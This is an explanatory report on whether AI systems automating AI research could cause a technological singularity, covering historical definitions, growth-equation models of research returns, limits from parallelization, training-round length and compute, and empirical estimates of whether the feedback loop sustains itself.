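# Whether AI-Accelerated Research Could Produce a Technological Singularity

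## What a technological singularity is and how automated research might cause one

A technological singularity is a period in which technology advances so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what happens next. In the strict mathematical sense, it is growth that would reach infinity in a finite time. Writers have proposed several causes since the 1950s, but the one that matters most in 2026 is AI systems that do AI research. If each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, progress could speed up until it amounts to a singularity. But errors, ideas that get harder to find, or shortages of chips, electricity, data and skilled people could instead limit it to growth that is fast but ordinary.

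AI already helps to develop AI, in a limited way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By August, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both said that the world was in the singularity, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken of its "foothills". Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. A coding assistant that saves AI researchers a few hours a week would arguably meet that definition, but older definitions require much more. Axios also notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

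### What people have meant by the word

The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in the 1950s, in a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology in general. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased the conversation. The idea of a machine that improves machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with a first-rate mind, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow.

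Three years later Good turned this into an argument, which *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Today the term "intelligence explosion" usually means that AI speeds up AI progress enough to compress years of advances into months or less.

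Good's argument gives a reason to expect a better machine after the first one, but no reason to expect the improvement to be large or quick. If each generation is harder to improve than the last, progress can become very slow even though the machines keep getting better. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Much of the present dispute is about whether something like this thesis holds for AI research.

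Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the emphasis from the machine to people's ability to predict what comes after it. He defined the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than human ones would be driving events. He expected it between 2005 and 2030, so that forecast is still open. In the same essay, he wrote that if no singularity came, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work. He got that date wrong, but the question is still whether machines can take over the design work.

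In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Any single technology, such as the integrated circuit, follows an S-curve and flattens out, but a new one takes over. For Kurzweil, the singularity is the part of the overall growth curve that looks vertical to an unaided human. Mathematically, he writes, there is "no discontinuity", and growth rates stay finite. This is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that trends stop being a guide at the singularity, because Kurzweil extrapolates through it to predict when a thousand dollars of computing would match one human brain (around 2023) and all human brains (around 2049).

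Economists prefer to define a technological singularity by growth rates. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) compares definitions from 28 publications. William Nordhaus sets the threshold at economic growth of 20% a year. Robin Hanson describes a world economy whose doubling time falls from about 15 years to between a week and a month. The strictest definition comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), which distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity on a particular date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

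### How AI systems could build their successors

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, first to make the model predict text well and then to make it score well on tasks and on people's ratings of its answers. Running the model means loading the trained numbers onto chips and computing its responses, and a company can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. Compute is the hardware and processing used to train models, run them and test research ideas. An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a code editor.

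With agents that can do research, the loop runs as follows:

1. Agents propose a change to an algorithm, to the training data or to the training method. They write the code, run a small experiment and read the result.
2. Some of the changes work. They yield more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less.
3. The next model incorporates these changes, so the same chips can now run more copies, or more capable ones.
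4. Those copies make up a larger or better research workforce, which goes back to looking for changes.

Automated research differs from ordinary research tools because it enlarges the workforce, while a tool such as a better microscope only helps the biologists already there. When AI researchers become cheaper to run, more of them can be put to work, without the decades it takes to raise and educate a human researcher.

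The software route needs no new chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats it as the simplest model of the loop, in which better algorithms let more "AI researchers" run on a fixed stock of compute, and those researchers find better algorithms. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research group Forethought, divides the hardware route into a chip-technology loop, in which AI systems design better chips, and a chip-production loop, in which they help to make more of them. Forethought puts the chance that a loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgments, not measurements, and they don't cover when a loop would start. The software loop has the lowest odds but could start soonest, because a company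 can put a new algorithm to use within weeks, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. People disagree about how much AI must contribute for the term to apply. In 2007, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself, whereas today's models mostly help people train a separate successor. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Cunningham reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, calls that the "maximalist" version and contrasts it with a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs' productivity begins to compound. Two people with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement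 has begun. The broad sense, which covers a feedback loop of any strength, is safer to use because it leaves the loop's strength to be measured.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed milestones for how fully AI research, or any other sector, has been automated. At "adequacy", machines can keep the work going without humans, but only barely. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people would. At "supremacy", the work would go better without people.

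### Four patterns of growth

Even if research were completely automated, it would still be uncertain how the pace of progress would change. The table gives illustrative numbers for a quantity, such as the capability that researchers can get from a fixed amount of compute, whose first doubling takes a year.

| Pattern | Months taken by each of five doublings | Total months | If the pattern never broke |
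|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 | Finite on every date |
| One-off rise in the growth rate | 12, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 36 | Finite on every date |
| Superexponential growth | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 23.25 | Infinite at month 24 |
| Sudden jump | 12, 0, 0, 12, 12 | 36 | Finite on every date |

Only superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, can reach a mathematical singularity. The doubling times in that row, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on, never add up to more than 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. But shrinking doubling times are not enough to guarantee a singularity. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second 12/2, the third 12/3, and so on, the total time would eventually exceed any limit. The growth rate would still climb without limit, but growth would not reach infinity in finite time.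 This is a Type I explosion, and Kurzweil's curve for computing is of the same type. The faster-shrinking series in the table gives a Type II explosion.

A one-off rise in the growth rate can still be enormous. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* gives the example of the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to over two percent a year. It changed nearly everything about how people live, but forecasters could then use the new rate as a trend.

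Suppose that an observer at month 18 correctly reports that the pace of progress has doubled. The report fits both the one-off rise and superexponential growth, because both rows show one doubling in the first twelve months and another in the next six. The next doubling would distinguish them, but with noisy data it would probably take several. The total number of doublings can also mislead, since the one-off rise and the sudden jump both reach five at month 36 by different paths. A measured speed-up is therefore not evidence for any one of the three unusual patterns unless it comes with a record of how the pace changed over time.

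Superexponential growth does occur in real data, and one famous case shows how it can end. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, on this curve, the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960 and would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. It would go to infinity on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, said the curve gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. Then it failed, and the date passed with just over eight billion people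 alive. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that it failed because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth must eventually stop following any curve that goes to infinity. For AI, the practical question is how far progress would go before that happened. A feedback loop that accelerates through three doublings and one that accelerates through thirty could fit the same equation early on but would lead to very different worlds.

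### Measuring capability

Telling the patterns apart requires a measure of AI capability, and the available measures are imperfect. The most basic is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model real software and a real bug report, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's tests. Anthropic reports that models' scores on it rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and it can no longer show progress, let alone acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one score.

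The other common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The evaluation organisation METR reports time horizons at 50% and 80% success. According to Anthropic, the horizon on software tasks rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. A 12-hour horizon at 50% means that the agent succeeds on half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours. It does not mean that the agent works for 12 hours or that its results are reliable.

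Neither scale has natural units. Going from one hour to two may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from ten hours to twenty, and nobody knows how much extra research ability a point on the index represents. The same progress can therefore curve upward on one scale and follow a straight line on another. The time horizon also gets harder to measure as it grows. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, at 16 hours or more and described that as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

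### Three separate claims

Talk of a singularity tends to run three claims together, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **AI speeds up AI research.** The same research takes less time, or a team gets more of it done, with AI systems than without them.
2. **The speed-up sustains itself.** AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute.
3. **The speed-up amounts to a discontinuity.** Capability jumps well above the level that the earlier trend predicted, which is more than a steeper slope.

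AI can speed up research without causing lasting acceleration. Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, efficiency gains compound while people still set the direction, or AI systems build their successors unaided. It thinks the second is the most likely. Even in that future, it expects bottlenecks to shift from one part of the work to another. Its engineers have already hit one, because they now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Amdahl's law is the general principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole.

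Even fully automated AI research would not necessarily produce a singularity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Clark puts the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Even then, each generation would arrive faster than the last only if gains in research ability outpaced the growing difficulty of the research. Growth models try to estimate which effect is larger. With decreasing returns, a fully automated loop on a fixed stock of chips would slow down.

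A discontinuity is different from self-sustaining acceleration, and either could occur without the other. One brilliant idea, from a person or a machine, could raise capability far above trend in a month, after which progress could return to its old pace for years. Self-sustaining acceleration could also build up smoothly, with each model about as capable as the last few suggested it would be, and still lead to a period that nobody had foreseen from the trend lines.

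## Growth models: when automated research keeps accelerating

### The argument in words

In 2010 David Chalmers restated Good's argument as three premises, so that people could dispute them one at a time. The first is that there will be AI as intelligent as a person. The second is that if there is, there will later be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person. The third is that if there is AI+, there will later be AI++, which is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

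The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that the ability to design minds rises in proportion to intelligence. Suppose people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and fifty such rounds multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. Chalmers thought the returns could be even higher. He argued that Alan Turing had a fairly small advantage in intelligence over an average person, yet his designs led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing much.

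In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this argument assumes a great deal of growth on very little evidence. Even if a few rounds of self-improvement succeed, a singularity requires the improvement to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and few quantities have ever grown like that for long. Thorstad also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually constrain growth. Large increases in computing power have also tended to produce modest gains in performance. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in programs' ratings.

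The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because the usual chess rating, Elo, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither scale is obviously right. But Thorstad's demand for evidence doesn't depend on chess, and the Turing example does little to meet it, because one brilliant person's large advance in the 1930s is hardly evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement, when the easy advances are gone.

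*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) expresses a similar worry mathematically. It uses philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which a system's rate of improvement rises with the effort put into it ("optimization power") and falls with its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel, and the system keeps improving itself but only by a fixed amount each year. The essay concedes that this objection is not decisive, since resistance might not rise that way. Growth economists have a standard equation for comparing effort and resistance.

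### The growth equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this equation to AI research. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises.
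- E is effective research labour, which counts human and automated researchers together and adjusts for their speed and skill.
- λ (lambda) is the return to adding researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work and get in each other's way.
- β (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same team adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

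With a constant number of human researchers, percentage growth declines for any β above 0. A field can maintain its growth rate only by hiring more researchers, as most fields have done.

Full automation changes this because E now depends on A. Suppose an algorithmic improvement halves the compute needed to run a research agent. The same chips can then run twice as many agents, so E doubles whenever A doubles. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

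growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress keeps accelerating with no new chips or people. If λ is smaller, progress continues but the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. The case in *Don't Fear the Reaper* where effort and resistance cancel has λ = 1 and β = 2, so r is 0.5. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which also has a threshold of 1 but generally differs from λ/β.

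The assumption that E rises in proportion to A is somewhat doubtful. Better software makes AI systems more capable as well as letting more copies run on the same compute. The assumption suits the extra copies, but Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to convert capability into an equivalent number of researchers in the same way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the benchmark model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its alternative model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. A model that counts researchers overstates the value of progress that mainly adds copies of mediocre systems, and understates the value of progress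 that mainly makes systems excellent.

### A worked example and its mirror image

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

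The table compares this case with one in which λ and β are swapped, so that r is about 0.72. Both cases start at the same speed.

| Doubling of software quality | Months taken if r ≈ 1.39 | Total months | Months taken if r ≈ 0.72 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 18.1 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 13.3 | 41.5 |
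| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 22.8 | 81.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 39.1 | 150.7 |

With r above 1, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after about 17 months. With r below 1, the same nine doublings take twelve and a half years.

A company that had just automated its research could go months without knowing which of the two cases it was in. After six months, software is about 2.6 times better in one case and 2.4 times better in the other, a difference well within the error of any existing measure. After a year, it is about 13 times better in the first and 5 times better in the second.

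If the accelerating column continued forever, its total would never pass 19 months, so the equation gives infinite software quality at 19 months. The pace of progress is inversely proportional to the time left before that point, so progress would reach 100 times its initial speed less than two months after reaching 10 times.

Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as a sign that the model has broken down. Economists have tested such equations on growth rates of a few percent a year, far below the rates here. Even infinite labour would not produce infinite progress, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Physical limits must also eventually push r below 1. Even the tenfold figure depends on λ and β staying constant while software becomes nearly 400 times better on the same chips.

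The choice of λ also affects the timing. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd, since economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Keeping the same r but setting λ to 1 makes β about 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months. Two people who agree on r, and therefore on whether the loop accelerates, can still disagree about the date, because how quickly it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β.

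### Software alone, on fixed hardware

The worked example starts from today's pace of progress, which may be too slow a starting point. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than present ones, which could easily be wrong.

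Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, allows for such a jump. They estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and suggested that full automation could cut this to a month or two, even before the improved software sped up research further. They also considered that the first adequate systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people, and the jump would come later, as running costs fell.

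They explain what happens after the jump with a toy model in which automated researchers write papers. One system writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two systems. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers, which take two systems three months, and the third needs eighteen, which take four systems four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half, later ones take less and less time, and the total time for all the doublings converges on eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. For progress to slow, the difficulty has to grow faster than the workforce,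 which in the toy model means more than doubling each time.

Their figures also show that software progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the recent yearly improvement of the best AI systems from all sources, including more and better chips. A loop that fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration could therefore match the recent pace for a year without new hardware, starting from systems that can already automate AI research. With r = 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series takes less than three months.

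Steady exponential growth looks unlikely, since it requires r to be exactly 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people could produce it anyway by adding barriers when progress felt too fast and removing them when it felt too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

Fixed hardware could also reduce r itself, because researchers need compute to test ideas. The equation does not determine the size of this effect, so it would have to be estimated from data.

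### Loops that run through other sectors

AI can improve chip design as well as algorithms, and a company that sells better AI products to the rest of the economy earns more money to spend on compute. Each of these adds a feedback loop, and several loops together can keep research accelerating even if each is too weak to do so alone.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses each link in a loop as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength, and adding the strengths of all the loops gives the total response of algorithmic improvement to the existing level of algorithms. Progress accelerates only if this total is above 1.

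Suppose β is 1.01 again. The direct effect of past progress on new progress is 1−β, or −0.01. Suppose also that making algorithms 1% better makes AI systems 1% more capable, which speeds up algorithmic research by 0.8%. This loop has a strength of 0.8, so the total is 0.79 and progress slows down. If revenue from better AI also paid for more research compute, and this second loop had a strength of 0.3, the total would be 1.09 and progress would accelerate. These numbers are invented, but they show why the total can pass 1 before AI does all the research.

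In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a full growth model on this idea, with several research sectors that raise one another's productivity. The model includes technological feedback, as when progress in one sector helps researchers in another, and economic feedback, as higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

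The 5% figure is surprising, and it makes the software-only case look cautious. But the six-year figure comes from one simple simulation and marks the point at which growth becomes infinite, so the model must stop being accurate before then. The paper also finds that tasks resistant to automation need not prevent the explosion if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite this result and add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. The economic loop also depends on factories, power supplies and customers, which add delays.

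These models are less independent than one would expect from the number of papers. Davidson is an author of this paper, Forethought's, and Chan and colleagues'. All three are based on the same equation by the economist Charles Jones, so their agreement is only about as reliable as that equation.

### How many researchers can work at once

Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers suddenly has the equivalent of 20 million. With λ = 1, its progress becomes 10,000 times as fast, and a doubling that used to take 4.5 months takes about 20 minutes, which few people would believe. A lower λ makes the jump smaller, but a large enough workforce can still make up the difference.

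Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is a flaw in the standard models. A robot factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, however many engineers join its design team, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over. The amount of research effort a project can absorb at any moment is limited by what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams are an example, since they let one project use more compute at once.

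Experiments are part of the limit, because the computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips therefore allow more runs at once but don't make any one run much shorter. Coordination is another limit, since a million researchers help only if they try different things and learn from one another's results. AI systems have an advantage here because they can share code and experiment logs instantly and don't need years of education, but copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

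The outcome then depends on how quickly the limit rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

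Roughly adapting the earlier example shows how much this can matter. If the number of researchers a company can usefully employ rises more slowly than software quality, as A^0.8, then with the same λ and β each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 76%, and the model reaches infinity after about five years instead of 19 months. If the number rises as A^0.72, the doublings stay at about 4.5 months indefinitely. If it rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though r is still 1.39, which implied explosive growth in the earlier example.

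Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. But he argues that the usual evidence, which compares past growth in algorithm quality with past growth in research effort, cannot establish that one will happen or when. His model also rules out an explosion on fixed inputs if quality has grown more slowly than effort, but if quality has grown faster, whether one occurs depends on the unmeasured parameter. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when the extra agents begin to duplicate work.

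### The time between rounds of improvement

Trammell's limit concerns how much work researchers can do in parallel. Ord looks at how long each round of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. Real improvements arrive in steps. Researchers finish a training method, use it to train a model, put the model to work, and start the next round from there. The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement went back into research immediately.

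If every round of research takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of progress, so the total by that date is also finite. Progress can still be superexponential, because each round can bring a larger percentage gain than the last.

Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. As with the doubling times discussed earlier, halving each time is quick enough, but shrinking as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is not. The gain per round can then stay constant or even shrink, as long as the gains add up without limit. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and they run on those computers themselves, the next doubling takes one year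 and the one after that six months, so computer speed reaches infinity after four years.

Chan and colleagues note that training runs for new models can take three months or more, but in the worked example, their equation has software doubling in less time than that from the third doubling on. If the exponents and starting growth rate stay the same but improvements take effect only once every three months, software is about 18 times better after 18 months. The continuous equation has it about 1,900 times better by then, and a month away from infinity. The delay therefore removes the singularity and slows progress considerably, but software still improves at an accelerating rate and is 110 times better after two years.

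Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten the rounds. If algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. They write that if each run is "somewhat faster than the last", training time could approach zero, so the need to retrain would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. Under Ord's stricter test, making each run somewhat faster isn't enough. He also finds it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but the gains probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

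Ord seems to have the stronger argument about the mathematical singularity, but the two sides disagree much less about a large acceleration. He sketches a path in which growth speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, until they reach some minimum length. If each round then improves AI by a constant proportion, progress settles into a much faster exponential and eventually levels off near some ceiling. Apart from the ceiling, this is a gradual version of the one-off rise in the growth rate described earlier. Even if automation only made everything ten times as fast, AI would advance as much each year as it would in a decade of human-led research.

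### From conditions to measurements

A growth model shows what follows if certain conditions hold, but the values of λ and β, the limit on useful researchers and the minimum length of a round must come from elsewhere. Small errors in these can reverse the result. With β at 1.01, the model eventually reaches infinity if λ is 1.05, but growth slowly fades if λ is 0.97. Nobody can measure either number that precisely.

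Ord shows that whether a loop ends in a singularity depends on its whole future path, so even a perfect measurement over a limited period cannot confirm or exclude one without a strong assumption about the shape of the curve. In his example, a capability measure grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every date, though many readers of the economic models would take it for the start of a singularity. A value of r above 1 is some evidence that acceleration would continue, and Ord would also want to know how r has been changing and how far companies can cut the generation time.

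Current estimates tentatively suggest that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for it to do so, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising.

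## Estimates from past data: diminishing returns and the need for computing power

Economists estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. If software quality doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. The method works only while the technology improves at a fairly steady percentage rate. In the growth equation, a steady rate means that λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, so dividing A's growth rate by E's gives λ/β, which is r.

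The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). By the 2010s, keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Agriculture and drug development also needed far more research to sustain their pace. Even so, chip density doubled about twenty times over roughly forty years while research effort doubled only about four times, which implies an r of about 5, well above 1.

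The estimate of 5 is for chips, a different technology, and doesn't carry over to AI software. Chan and colleagues also point out that Bloom's team measured effort by research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software loop on fixed chips, only the labour grows, so the relevant r is lower.

### Estimates for AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and measured output with existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38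 to 2.71, so the data for those fields are consistent with either an accelerating loop or a fading one.

A count of language papers misses a lot of the research effort behind language models. For example, these models rely on residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a network, and that idea owes much to computer vision. The effect on r depends on how fast the missing effort grew. If academic research grew more slowly than the effort in the count, total effort also grew more slowly than it seems, and the true r is higher than estimated. The output measure is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and so assumed that the rate was constant.

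The average λ of 1.40 is also suspect, since duplicated work would normally keep it below 1. One likely explanation is that the field added chips as it added researchers, so some gains from compute were attributed to researchers. The method could also be at fault, because when progress is steady, the data determine the ratio of λ to β much more precisely than either number. Doubling both fits the data about equally well. The high λ therefore casts more doubt on how quickly the loop would accelerate than on whether it would accelerate at all.

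Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based only on OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They guessed that compute accounted for about two-thirds of research spending, and weighted the two growth rates accordingly. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year over the same period, which makes r about 0.96. This measure doesn't require counting papers, but it leaves out what OpenAI learned from other people's research.

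All these estimates describe a period when compute and labour grew together. After automation, the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of chips available for their experiments. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, doubling the workforce on fixed chips raises effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts r to a third of its earlier value. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and only the very top of the language-model interval stays above 1.

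This correction is much larger than any needed for the problems with the data, and it reverses the conclusion. But it assumes the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which more labour can always make up for missing compute, and each 1% cut in compute takes the same percentage increase in labour to offset. The correction is too large if labour can replace compute more easily than that, and too small if replacing it is harder.

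### Whether researchers can replace compute

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they keep the ratio the same because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the elasticity is 0.

The table shows what this means for automated research, assuming that researchers and compute contribute equally at the start and that the stock of chips then stays fixed.

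| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | Research effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only to a limit. The row for 0.83 matches an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025), in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress about 30 times as fast. Such a compute bottleneck would rule out a singularity from software alone. But a thirtyfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into four months, so whether the limit is 2 or 30 matters at least as much as whether there is one.

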